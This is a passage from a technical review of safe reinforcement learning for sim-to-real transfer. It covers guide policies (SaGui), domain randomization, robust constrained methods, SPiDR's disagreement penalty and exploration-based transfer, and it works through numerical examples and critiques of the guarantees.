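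q(x, a) = c_prac(x, a) + γ Σ P_prac(x′ | x, a) Σ π_guide(a′ | x′) q(x′, a′).

The guide's expected cost in practice satisfies exactly this equation, and for γ below 1 the equation has only one solution. Hence Q(s, a) = Q_prac(Ξ(s), a). (Yang and colleagues prove this by induction instead, using an agent that spends T steps in practice and then switches to the real environment.)

Next, the guide is safe in practice, so Q_prac(Ξ(s), a) ≤ ℓ_prac. Finally, the second assumption says that ℓ_prac ≤ ℓ_real. Together:

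Q(s, a) = Q_prac(Ξ(s), a) ≤ ℓ_prac ≤ ℓ_real.

This reasoning holds only if the guide meets the practice limit from every state-action pair. The paper's definition of a safe policy is weaker, since it limits only the average cost from the starting states. Safety in this weaker sense also transfers, provided runs start in corresponding states equally often in both environments.

The theorem has no term for a mismatch between the practice and real dynamics. Lowering ℓ_prac to allow for one, as with the simulation lemma, would require a bound on the mismatch, and SaGui was supposed to make such a bound unnecessary.

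### When Ξ drops something that matters

Suppose a robot brakes beside a hazard 20 times in a run. It always stops in time on a dry floor, but on an icy floor it slides into the hazard half the time, and each slide incurs a cost of 1. The cost limit is 5 in both environments, with no discounting. Ξ keeps the positions of the robot and the hazards but drops the floor's grip.

If the laboratory floor is dry, the guide's expected cost is 0 in practice and 10 on ice, twice the limit. Mixing dry and icy floors in equal shares doesn't solve the problem. Each braking then has a 25% chance of ending in the hazard, so the expected cost in practice is 5, which is within the limit, but the cost on ice is still 10. The mixed laboratory gives the right average for a robot that will meet both floors equally often, but underestimates the cost for one that works only on ice.

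Ξ has to keep information about grip so that the guide can learn to brake earlier on ice. This works only if the robot can sense the grip. If it can't, the designer could train on ice alone, which would produce a slow but safe robot.

The proof can't warn anyone that Ξ has dropped too much. An older method avoids the issue by assuming from the start that practice will be misleading. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, trained a robot arm in simulation and then ran it in the real world with weak motors, so that its mistakes would do little damage. They let the force rise only as the measured rate of unsafe events fell, to maintain

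(unsafe rate) × (torque limit) ≤ damage limit.

With a damage limit of 1, an arm that is unsafe half the time may use a torque of 2, and one that is unsafe 10% of the time may use 10. The method also adds an allowance for how much the unsafe rate could rise after the next update. Held and colleagues don't need a mapping, but they have to assume that a weaker robot does less damage. That is reasonable for an arm that might knock over a cup, but not for a robot on a tightrope, which falls just as far if its legs are weak.

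### How the guide and the student share control

A policy that never moves is safe but useless as a guide, so Yang and colleagues reward the guide in the practice environment for the distance it covers at each step and for varying its actions. They concede that this doesn't directly reward exploration. A robot driving in circles, for example, would get the full distance reward. In their tests, the guide still covered more ground than one trained only to vary its actions.

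The student learns from the task reward plus a term for imitating the guide:

r(s, a) + β log π_guide(a | Ξ(s)).

With only a few possible actions, the logarithm is never positive, so the extra term is a penalty. The penalty is 0.69β for an action that the guide would choose half the time and 4.6β for one that it would choose one time in a hundred. The weight β rises while the student's estimated cost is above the limit, so that the student has to copy the guide closely, and falls while the cost is below the limit, so that the student can concentrate on the task.

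Imitation alone can't protect the robot early in the student's training, so the two policies also share control. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of sharing it. Under *linear decay*, the guide starts with full control and hands it over on a fixed schedule, whether or not the student has become safe. Under *control-switch*, the student starts every episode, and after the first step with a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The guide can then help avoid further costs in that episode, but it can't prevent the first one.

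Shared control complicates learning because the student learns partly from actions it would not have chosen. The algorithm weights each sample by how likely the student was to take the action, relative to the policy that took it, and keeps the weight between 0.1 and 2. With control-switch, it also draws only a quarter of its training data from the guide's steps.

The theorem covers the guide acting alone. Yang and colleagues offer experiments for the student and for the mixture of the two, although control-switch is closer to having a proof than they say. Before the guide takes over, the student incurs a cost on only one step, the one that triggers the switch. If that step was action a in state s, the expected cost from there on is the guide's Q(s, a). The chain above keeps this within ℓ_real, so the expected cost of the whole episode is within the limit too.

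The argument requires the guide to meet the limit from every state-action pair the student might hand over, but in practice the guide trains on the states it reaches itself. A student racing towards a cluster of hazards could hand over control in a situation that a careful guide has never been in. Linear decay has no comparable argument, because an unsafe student can keep doing harm for as long as the schedule gives it control.

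### Experiments

Yang and colleagues judge a transfer method by comparing its agent with one that learns the real task from scratch. The *safety jump-start* is how much closer the transfer agent's expected cost is to the cost limit in the first episodes. If the limit is 25 and the agent learning from scratch starts with an expected cost of 70, a transfer agent that starts at 40 has a jump-start of 30. One that starts at 10 has a jump-start of 45, because reductions below the limit don't count. The *time to safety* is how many fewer steps the transfer agent needs on the real task to meet the limit. If both agents are safe throughout, the *return jump-start* and the *time to optimum* are the same comparisons for reward.

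All of these leave out the guide's own training. That is reasonable where practice is easy to get, but a claim that SaGui learns faster applies only to steps in the real environment.

The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds where a robot drives to a goal among hazards. Each unsafe interaction adds a safety cost of 1, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

| Environment | Robot | Obstacles | What changes between episodes | Cost limit |
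|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Neither goal nor hazard moves | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | Goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | Goal and all obstacles | 25 |

A policy that hits something 25 times in every episode of the dynamic environment would still count as safe. The robot senses the direction and distance of nearby objects, and Ξ deletes the goal readings.

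Two of the rival methods learned from scratch. SAC-λ is the algorithm that SaGui itself builds on, without a guide, and CPO changes its policy in small steps to stay near the limit. Yang and colleagues also gave both a version that had trained beforehand on the guide's practice task. The last rival, EGPO, has an expert that takes over when the student acts unsafely. Its expert had already trained on the real task, goal included, which is a large advantage over SaGui's guide. The results are for ten runs of each method:

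| Method | Within the limit throughout training? | Final policy acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-λ and CPO from scratch | No | Safe only in the easier environments |
| SAC-λ and CPO with pre-training | No | Mostly no better than from scratch |
| EGPO | Yes | Not safe without the expert |
| SaGui, linear decay | No | Weaker than with control-switch |
| SaGui, control-switch | Yes | Safe and high-scoring in all three |

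The most useful result is that pre-training failed. An agent that starts from a safe policy and updates it for a new reward can lose the safe behaviour, whereas SaGui keeps the guide fixed and trains a separate student. EGPO also keeps its expert fixed and was safe during training, but its student learned only from the expert's demonstrations and never became safe on its own.

Further tests in the static environment varied one part of the method at a time. When the student collected all the data, it broke the limit early in training. When the guide collected all of it, training was safe but the student never found a good safe policy. Fixing the imitation weight, or reducing it on a schedule, made no difference to safety but slowed the student's learning.

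"Within the limit" refers to the average over the ten runs, so single runs could have exceeded it. The tests also provide little evidence about the sim-to-real gap, because the practice environment was the same simulator with the goal removed. The third assumption, in its repaired form, was true by construction, much as ASE's analogies were exact in its two test worlds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may be useless if the costs change between practice and reality.

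### A laboratory between the simulator and the world

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, tested a related idea on a physical robot. After training in a simulator, the robot practises in a "laboratory" of rooms like those it will work in, where it should already be avoiding collisions. A learned filter estimates how close each proposed action would eventually bring the robot to an obstacle, even if the robot did its best to stay clear afterwards. If that is too close, a backup policy chooses the action instead. Because the filter can be wrong, the guarantee is based on the robot's success rate in the laboratory. If the laboratory rooms and the real rooms are random draws from the same distribution, that rate minus a penalty is a lower bound on the average success rate in new rooms. At 99% confidence, the basic formula gives a penalty of at least 0.07 with 1,000 rooms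 and 0.20 with 100, and more if the laboratory stage changes the policy a lot. With 1,000 rooms, Hsu and colleagues could guarantee that at least 70.8% of runs would be free of collisions and that at least 70.1% would also reach the goal. A four-legged robot then made 30 runs in ten real rooms, avoiding collisions in 26 runs and reaching the goal in 23. These results are consistent with the guarantee, but the laboratory was itself a simulation and the researchers picked real rooms that resembled it, so it is a matter of judgement whether the two sets of rooms share a distribution. Even if they do, the guarantee allows collisions in nearly three runs out of ten.

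### What followed

With control-switch, the guide steps in only after something has gone wrong. To allow an earlier takeover, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, transfer a danger detector instead of a policy. Their agent practises in a 10 × 10 grid where collisions with a moving obstacle do no harm, and learns to recognise states that can lead to a collision within two steps. In new 15 × 15 grids, a hand-written safe policy takes over whenever the detector raises an alarm. The agent had far fewer collisions than one that explored in the ordinary way. But the detector was only 92% accurate, and the method, like SaGui, relies on the dynamics staying the same.

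*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2026), co-written by SaGui's first author, is the most direct successor. It applies the approach to changing lanes on a simulated motorway. The cost is now graded, and grows as the car comes closer than 1.2 seconds to another vehicle. The guide, here called a teacher, takes over when the cost passes a threshold, which rises as takeovers become rarer.

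Huang and colleagues drop SaGui's theorem and instead bound how far the reward earned during training can differ from the teacher's. They say this doesn't show the cost limit holds. The bound is also very loose. With their γ of 0.99 and five actions, it is narrower than the full range of possible rewards only if the teacher's takeovers account for more than 99.4% of the disagreement between the two policies. In the setting that worked best, the teacher was meant to be in control about 5% of the time.

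The measured results are much better than the theory. In medium traffic, an untrained student crashed in 75% of episodes, while the teacher and the trained student each crashed in 1%. The trained student's average reward was 47.3, compared with the teacher's 30.4. When the surrounding cars instead followed recorded trajectories from US Highway 101, the trained student crashed in 9% of episodes and the four rival methods in 10% to 39%. Recorded cars don't brake for a car that cuts in front of them, which may explain part of the trained student's rise from 1% to 9%.

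## Penalising what simulators disagree about: SPiDR

SaGui makes no allowance for error in the practice dynamics. Most designers know that their simulator is wrong about something, such as how slippery the floor is, but don't know by how much. They can use *domain randomization*, which trains the agent on many simulators, each with a different guess, so that it learns to cope with the whole range. The designer chooses which physical parameters ξ to vary and a distribution μ to draw them from. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes dynamics randomization, which varies object masses, joint friction and contact forces and so changes what an action does, from visual randomization, which varies only lighting, textures and backgrounds.

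Domain randomization prepares the agent only for the kinds of variation the designer thought of. One refinement starts from calibrated real-world values and widens or narrows each range according to how well the policy does at the edges. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that even this adjusts only the parameters someone has selected. Adding more candidate simulators also weakens the theoretical guarantee. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a bound on the sim-to-real gap that grows like N³ log N, where N is the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates makes the bound more than eight times as large.

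### Why the simulated average can be too low

A designer with a cost limit ℓ can require the policy's expected cost, averaged over all the simulators, to stay at or below ℓ. But the average can meet this limit even when the policy's expected cost in one simulator is too high, as happened with the robot that trained equally on dry and icy floors.

Another problem remains even when no simulator is worse than the rest. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give a small example in which all the simulators are identical and close to reality. The agent makes one choice between two actions. Each leads to one of two permanent states, one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, the other with neither. With γ = 0.9, ending up in the first state costs 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Let the cost limit be 5.4 and the simulators be wrong by 0.1:

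| Action | Chance of the costly state in simulation | Simulated cost | Real chance | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Second | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Training picks the first action, because it earns more and its simulated cost is exactly at the limit. In reality its cost exceeds the limit, and only the second action is safe. A smaller error would have the same effect if the first action's simulated cost were still exactly at the limit. Optimisation tends to push policies to the limit, since staying well below it usually gives up some reward.

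### Planning for the worst case

*Robust* methods replace the average with a worst case. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as all plausible transition probabilities, for example those that fit past data. The policy must keep its cost within the limit under every member of the set, so it is safe in the real environment if the set contains the real dynamics.

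Finding such a policy is hard because the dynamics that are worst for reward may differ from those that are worst for cost, so training has to guard against both. Many ordinary solvers replace the cost limit with a penalty on harm and adjust the penalty until the policy meets the limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) explains that in the robust version of the problem, such a solver may fail to find a policy within the limit. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train the policy against an adversary that chooses the dynamics. When their method has to learn from samples, its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes eight times as many iterations.

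*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents RAMU, a compromise between the average and the worst case. RAMU trains in a single environment and generates variations on each step. If a step moved the robot forward by 10 centimetres, the variations might include 8.5 or 11. It draws five variations, each changing every coordinate's movement by up to 20%, ranks them by the cost they would lead to, and takes a weighted average. With the paper's settings, the worst variation gets about 46% of the weight and the best about 6%.

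They prove that this is equivalent to being safe on average under the worst permitted reweighting of the variations. The guarantee therefore depends on the designer's choice of variations and weights. They tested policies on five simulated tasks with altered physics:

| Training method | Share of tests within the cost limit |
|---|---|
| One simulator, no allowance for error | 51% |
| Randomization of a parameter that does not change in the tests | 55% |
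| Randomization of the parameter that changes in the tests | 76% |
| RAMU | 80% |
| An adversary that sometimes takes over the robot's actions | 82% |

Randomizing the wrong parameter was hardly better than not randomizing. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) returns to a full worst-case approach and reports 87%, compared with RAMU's 80%, with slightly lower reward.

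Most of these methods limit the expected total cost. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the largest single cost in a run, because one large violation can be catastrophic even if the expected total is small.

### A bound based on distance

As and colleagues wanted to keep domain randomization, which is easy to run, and add a safety margin for the simulators' errors. They measure those errors with the *Wasserstein distance*. Like K in the bisimulation metrics, this is the least movement needed to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other, but here movement is the amount of probability times the ordinary distance it travels. If a simulated car always stops after 10 metres and the real one after 10.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. The total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, because the two stopping points are different outcomes.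 But moving 1% of the probability by 10 metres also gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, so a small distance can still allow a rare, large error.

Their Lemma 4.1 states that, for any policy,

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL_C / (1 − γ)] · D.

D is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, over the state-action pairs the policy visits in simulation, with early steps counting more. L_C is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the expected future cost in the real environment can change per unit of distance between two states.

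The reasoning is that of the simulation lemma, except that one wrong step now changes the expected future cost by at most L_C · D. With γ = 0.9, L_C = 2 and D = 0.1, the extra term is

(0.9 × 2 / 0.1) × 0.1 = 1.8,

so the policy's simulated cost must be at least 1.8 below the limit.

L_C is small only if harm increases gradually. Suppose falling off a tightrope has a cost of 10, and a tenth of a metre separates a walker on the rope from one who is falling. L_C is then at least 100, and the same D requires a margin of 90. The lemma therefore suits tightrope walking much less well than a case where a car scrapes an obstacle slightly harder than expected.

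The policy can make D smaller by avoiding states and actions where the simulators are inaccurate. To encourage this, As and colleagues add a penalty to each step's cost, proportional to the distance at that state-action pair. Where the simulators are accurate, a policy trained this way can still get close to the limit.

Their Theorem 4.2 proves that a policy which meets the limit with this penalty included is safe in the real environment. At each state-action pair, the penalty uses the distance between reality and the simulator farthest from it. The penalty is larger than necessary because SPiDR applies γL_C/(1 − γ) times the distance at every step, and summing over steps adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). In the example with D = 0.1, a penalty of 0.18 per step would add up to the required 1.8, but theirs is 1.8 per step and adds up to 18. The safety guarantee still holds with the larger penalty,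 but in their two-action example it would rule out every policy.

### Replacing the distance with disagreement

Nobody can calculate the charge in Theorem 4.2, because it depends on the real dynamics. SPiDR (short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") uses the disagreement between simulators instead. It adds a few steps to ordinary domain randomization:

1. Draw a batch of simulators from μ and run the policy in each of them.
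2. For each simulator in the batch, draw a further group of n simulators. At every step, give the whole group the same state and action, and have each produce a next state.
3. Calculate the variance of these n predictions for each coordinate of the state, and add the variances together. Call the sum v(s, a).
4. Record the cost of the step as c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a), where λ is a number the designer chooses.
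5. Train the policy to earn as much reward as it can within the limit on this higher cost, using any standard method.

One such method, CRPO, adjusts the policy to reduce cost whenever the estimated cost is over the limit, and otherwise adjusts it to increase reward.

Suppose four simulators predict that a braking car will stop after 9.8, 10, 10 and 10.2 metres. The variance is 0.02, so with λ = 50 the step receives an added safety penalty of 1, the same as for a violation in many benchmarks. At low speed, the predictions might differ by only a centimetre or two, and the penalty would be close to zero. So the car learns to brake early, or to drive slowly near obstacles.

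### When the simulators agree and are all wrong

If all the tightrope simulators leave out the wind, as the practice rope did, they may all predict that a careful step ends in the same place. If they do, v is zero and SPiDR adds no penalty, however many simulators the designer draws.

The two-action example has the same problem in a less obvious form. All its simulators have the same probabilities, but v is still above zero because each simulator draws its next state at random. If the two permanent states are one unit apart, v is about 0.24 for the unsafe action and 0.25 for the safe one, so SPiDR's penalty is slightly larger for the safe action. With λ = 1, the best policy it allows still takes the unsafe action 73% of the time, at a real cost of about 6.06. To work, λ must be exactly 3.6, since a lower value allows the unsafe action and a higher one leaves no policy within the limit. The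 designer could not work out this value from the simulators.

As and colleagues give conditions under which disagreement can stand in for the true distance:

- The real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators, and so is each simulator. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which must be at most ε. It is infinite if something can happen in reality that never happens in any simulator, so this condition excludes the missing wind.
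- The state space has a limited size.
- The predictions always have some minimum spread, so the simulators never agree perfectly.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the distance to the worst simulator is at most

C₁v(s, a) + C₂ε + (terms that shrink as n grows).

The term C₂ε remains however many simulators the designer uses. It follows from the paper's proof that C₂ is a little more than 4/3 of the largest distance between any two states. If that distance is 10 metres and ε is 0.01, C₂ε is more than 0.13 metres. With the earlier values of γ and L_C, this adds about 2.4 to the bound on cost.

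SPiDR has no separate penalty for this leftover. A large enough λ can cover it, because the third condition keeps v above some minimum. How large λ must be depends on ε, which measures how wrong the simulators are. As and colleagues are right that a suitable λ exists under their conditions, but the designer has to find it some other way.

### Choosing λ

The SPiDR paper recommends measuring the typical size of v during training and starting with values of λ that make the penalty about as large as an ordinary cost. The designer then starts testing on the real system with the policy trained with the largest λ. If that policy is safe, the designer tests policies trained with smaller values until the real cost is close to the limit.

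The first trial needs no real data, but it is safe only if the largest λ is large enough. To ensure that it is, As and colleagues rely on knowledge of the simulator's quality. Later trials run less and less cautious policies on the real system, and the designer may find out that λ is too small only when a policy breaks the limit. This is acceptable for a toy car but would be much harder to justify for a machine that could kill someone. When Tangri and Calliess later tested SPiDR, it stayed within the limit in all three environments, with λ tuned separately for each.

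### Results on a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two physical robots, after training the policies only in simulation.

**The race car** was a small remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. Each collision was measured by the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted for more. Over five trials, SPiDR stayed within the limit. The car trained with plain randomization met the limit in simulation but went far over it in reality. It also earned less reward, because it often overshot the goal.

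They also tried lowering the simulated cost limit, which is the uniform margin that the simulation lemma suggests. This reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the limit, even with a simulated limit of zero, which the solver failed to meet in simulation. A uniform margin makes the car equally cautious everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

**The Unitree Go1**, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost at every step on which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, because the legs can then hit each other. Each policy had ten trials. SPiDR again kept the cost within the limit and plain randomization did not. Both lost a similar amount of reward when moved to the real robot. The result was the same with a different learning algorithm.

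RAMU completed only about 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RAMU, which trained in a single simulator with its default settings, and As and colleagues suggest that it might have done better with domain randomization.

They also ran six simulated tasks, using one simulator in place of the real environment. In five, the test changed something that was the same in every training simulator, such as the length of a pole or the friction of the floor. In the sixth, a simulated race car, training left out the forces on the tyres. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six, and plain randomization failed. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on four of the tasks but exceeded the limit on the race car.

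These tasks test the main objection because the simulators all shared a mistake. SPiDR probably still worked because different errors tend to matter in the same situations. When As and colleagues mapped v for a cart balancing a pole, disagreement was generally higher for stronger pushes and peaked when the pole was nearly upright. A policy that avoids strong pushes there is also less sensitive to a pole of the wrong length. Wind on a rope would be different if the simulators agreed about the outcome of a careful step, because the penalty would then not discourage that step.

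As and colleagues varied the number of simulators, n, from 1 to 128 on three tasks. With n = 1 there is no disagreement, so SPiDR is the same as plain randomization. From n = 8 upwards, the cost stayed within the limit on all three tasks, and up to n = 32 training took only slightly longer. Widening the range of the simulator parameters was less useful. On the simulated race car, plain randomization still broke the limit when they made the throttle range four times as wide.

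### Estimating the hidden parameters from real data

SPiDR stays equally cautious however long it runs in the real environment. An agent that remembers what has happened could work out which kind of environment it is in and adapt. Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, had already argued on theoretical grounds that memory is important in domain randomization.

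Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train a neural network to summarise recent experience as a short list of numbers, z. The list might reflect how heavy the car is or how well the tyres grip, although nobody tells the network what to record. The policy takes z into account when it chooses an action. In the real environment, the agent starts with a guess and refines it as it collects data. If ẑ is its estimate after N real steps and z* is the correct value, their Theorem 5.2 states that

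expected cost ≤ ℓ + L_c · E‖ẑ − z*‖,

where L_c limits how much the cost can change per unit of error in z. With L_c = 20, an average error of 0.3 allows an excess of 6 over the limit, and an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 1. The excess therefore shrinks as real data improve the estimate, which no amount of simulation can achieve in SPiDR.

The theorem assumes much of what a designer would want to find out. The real environment has to be one that the randomization could have produced, so the theorem again doesn't cover a wind that the simulator leaves out. The policy has to stay within the limit for every z, although training enforces the limit only on average. Han and Feng's definition of the error also assumes that the error goes to zero with enough data. The proof works only if L_c measures the effect of giving the policy a slightly wrong z while the real environment stays the same,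 but Han and Feng describe L_c as measuring the effect of a slight change in the environment.

The estimate is least accurate at the start, when the agent has no real data. Han and Feng therefore begin with a more cautious policy, based on the worst part of the range of possible costs, and relax the caution as data come in. If the caution lowers the cost by at least as much as the error in z could raise it, the policy stays within the limit. But they prove that a suitable level of caution exists only after some minimum number of real steps, which the agent has to take without the guarantee.

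They set the level of caution using simulations. Their theory calls for high estimates of the error and of L_c, but in practice they use the median, so the error in z is larger than the estimate in about half of the simulated environments.

The results are nevertheless good. They compared the methods on a robot that drives to a goal among hazards and on a car that smooths out stop-and-go traffic:

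| Method | Robot: cost (limit 10) | Robot: reward | Car: cost (limit 20) | Car: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |

Without the extra caution, the robot's cost was 10.1, so most of the improvement over plain randomization came from estimating z. Some test environments were outside the training range, with robots up to twice the normal weight, compared with at most one and a half times in training. The method stayed within the limit in those environments too, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

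SPiDR's cost of 11.2 on the robot task is over the limit, whereas As and colleagues kept it within the limit on a version of the same task. Han and Feng randomized the physics much more widely in training, and they argue that SPiDR becomes too cautious to learn well when its simulators differ a lot. All their "deployment" took place in simulation, so they did not test the method in a real environment, where faults are not programmed in.

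## When the finished policy does not transfer: carrying over ways to explore and ways to retreat

Training on varied simulators doesn't always produce a policy that works in the real environment. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck from the middle of a table to the edge. They varied the friction of the table and added noise to the robot's observations, but the policy still failed on the real arm. Further training on the real arm didn't fix it in any of six runs.

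They then used 20 million simulated steps to train 15 policies to behave in different ways around the task, and ran these policies on the real arm to collect data for learning. This time the robot learned to push the puck to the edge in all six runs. A small error in the simulated friction can spoil the precise movements needed to get a puck to the right place. Bumping into the puck takes much less precision, and every bump provides data about how the real puck slides.

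### How a transferred policy can hide the simulator's mistake

Wagenmaker and colleagues explain the failure with a version of the *combination lock*, a standard test case for exploration. At every step the agent chooses between two actions. Choosing the first keeps it on a particular path, and choosing the second even once takes it off the path for the rest of the episode. The simulator is accurate except for what happens at the end of the path. In simulation the path isn't worth following, so the best policy always chooses the second action, whereas the best policy in reality always chooses the first.

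Suppose the path is 20 steps long. An agent that acts at random reaches the end about once in a million episodes. An agent that starts from the simulator's policy and acts at random 10% of the time chooses the first action on only 5% of steps, so it reaches the end with probability 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. This makes it far less likely than the random agent to discover the mistake. A policy trained to visit every part of the simulator can go straight to the end of the path, because the simulator is accurate up to that point.

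### What the theorem requires

In the formal setting, an episode lasts H steps, the agent chooses from A actions, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The simulator and the real environment differ only in their dynamics. At every state-action pair, the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is at most ε_sim, which the designer does not need to know.

Both environments must also be *low-rank*, which means that d products are enough to give every transition probability:

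P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′).

The numbers φ₁ to φ_d are the *features* of a state-action pair. If d is small, the agent can learn about very many states from a modest amount of data. The agent knows the simulator's features but not those of the real environment.

The method has four steps:

1. In the simulator, train a set of exploratory policies for each step h of an episode. Together they have to produce data that varies in all d features at that step.
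2. In the real environment, follow one of these policies up to step h and then act at random until the episode ends. Half of the real episodes go to this.
3. Estimate the value of each action from the data by least-squares regression, working backwards from the last step, and derive a policy.
4. Use the remaining episodes to compare this policy with the simulator's best policy, and keep whichever earns more.

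The random actions in the second step are essential because the same state-action pair can have different features in the two environments, so data that covers the simulator's features may miss something that matters in reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the exploratory policies still get close to it, and that the number of remaining steps grows only logarithmically with the quantities involved. With two actions to choose from at each step, a random agent finds a particular sequence of log₂ H steps with probability 1/H, but a particular sequence of H steps with probability only 1/2^H.

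Their theorem applies if

ε_sim ≤ λ / (64dHA³),

where λ measures how well the simulator's policies can cover the feature that is hardest to reach. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then finds a policy within ε of the best one, provided that the number of real episodes is at least

c · (d²H¹⁶/ε⁸) · log(H|F|/δ).

Here c is a constant and |F| is the number of value functions that the regression chooses from.

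This is polynomial in H, while direct transfer with random exploration can need a number of episodes proportional to 2^H. For the 20-step lock, however, 2^H is about a million and H¹⁶ is about 6.6 × 10²⁰. H¹⁶ is smaller than 2^H only when episodes are longer than 108 steps.

The condition on ε_sim is also so strict that direct transfer would already do well wherever it holds. By the simulation lemma, the simulator's best policy loses at most 2H²ε_sim in reality. With two actions and two features, λ can be at most 1/2, so ε_sim can be at most 1/(2,048H) and the loss at most H/1,024. That is about 0.1% of H, the largest possible total reward, and more actions or features make it smaller. The theorem therefore shows how to remove a small loss, which matters a lot only if even the best policy earns very little. The puck policy failed completely, so the theorem supports the idea behind the robot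 experiment but doesn't really explain its result.

The experiments support the method more directly. Besides the puck, Wagenmaker and colleagues tried two tasks in which an altered simulator played the part of reality:

| Task | What changed after training | Direct transfer | Exploratory policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a hanging ball (simulated) | Range of movement, control frequency | Never learned | Learned |
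| Hammer in a nail (simulated) | Nail position and stiffness, beyond the training range | Learned slowly, with little success | Learned faster, with much more success |
| Push a puck (real arm) | Simulator replaced by reality | 0 of 6 runs | 6 of 6 runs |

In the ball task, the agent got a reward only for touching the ball. The directly transferred policy never touched it, so the agent had nothing to learn from. The exploratory policies touched it occasionally, which was enough for the agent to learn. Their exploration had some direction because their training rewarded them partly for doing the task and partly for behaving differently from one another.

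None of this is safe exploration. The setting has no costs or forbidden states, and the proof relies on an agent that acts at random until the episode ends. On the tightrope, this agent would walk carefully to the middle and then take random steps. ASE also directs its exploration towards the information it needs, but it never leaves its safe set.

### How wrong a simulator can be and still help

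Wagenmaker and colleagues allow a simulator to be slightly wrong everywhere. Jiang (2018) proves in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* that a simulator can be worthless even if it is badly wrong in only one place.

His example is a grid world with a reward behind a wall that has one gate. An episode ends if the agent runs into an obstacle. If the gate could be in any of 1,000 places, an agent that tries them one by one needs about 500 episodes on average. A simulator that shows a solid wall is wrong about only one state-action pair, yet it doesn't save the agent any attempts. A simulator that shows the gate in the wrong place is no better, because once the agent has run into the wall there and corrected the mistake, the simulator shows a solid wall too.

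To exclude such cases, Jiang requires the simulator to be *always optimistic*. No matter which of its mistakes are corrected, the best policy in the corrected simulator must still earn at least as much reward there as the best real policy earns in the real environment. A simulator with the true gate and three false ones meets this condition. The agent may spend some episodes on false gates, but correcting them never removes the true one. If the condition fails, the guarantee weakens to the lowest value the best policy has in any partly corrected simulator.

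The agent follows the simulator's best policy in the real environment and stops if it earns about as much as the simulator predicted. Otherwise it keeps collecting data until it has enough to correct a state-action pair, and then plans again. With k wrong pairs and total rewards between 0 and 1, the number of real episodes is, up to logarithmic factors,

k(k + log(1/δ))H⁴/ε³.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula for the number of episodes, so a simulator of a large environment can be very useful if it has only a few mistakes. When k is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the number of episodes.

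Designers often can't edit a simulator's dynamics, so Jiang gives a second version that ends a simulated episode when the agent reaches a state-action pair where it has found the simulator to be wrong. This replaces H⁴ with H², but the agent avoids all routes through those pairs, even good ones.

Even small errors count as mistakes, though. In the first version, a state-action pair is wrong if its simulated dynamics differ from the real ones by more than ε/(10H²) in total variation distance. In the second, the threshold is ε/(5H). For 20-step episodes and ε = 0.1, these thresholds are 0.000025 and 0.001. A simulator with slightly wrong friction would probably exceed both almost everywhere, so k would be close to the total number of state-action pairs.

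For errors of that kind, *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019) assumes a known bound β on both the L1 distance between simulated and real transition probabilities and the error in the reward, at every state-action pair. The best achievable value after any action then differs between simulator and reality by at most β/(1 − γ)². So if an action's simulated value is more than about 2β/(1 − γ)² below that of the best action, the agent can discard it without trying it in reality. The number of real samples the agent needs is proportional to the number of actions that remain.

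With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.001, the threshold is 20 on a scale of 100, so the simulator rules out only very bad actions. At β = 0.005, the threshold reaches 100 and the simulator rules out nothing. Feng and colleagues also prove that if all actions look equally good in the simulator, learning takes about as many samples as starting from scratch. They assume the agent can sample any real state-action pair on request, which is generous for a robot.

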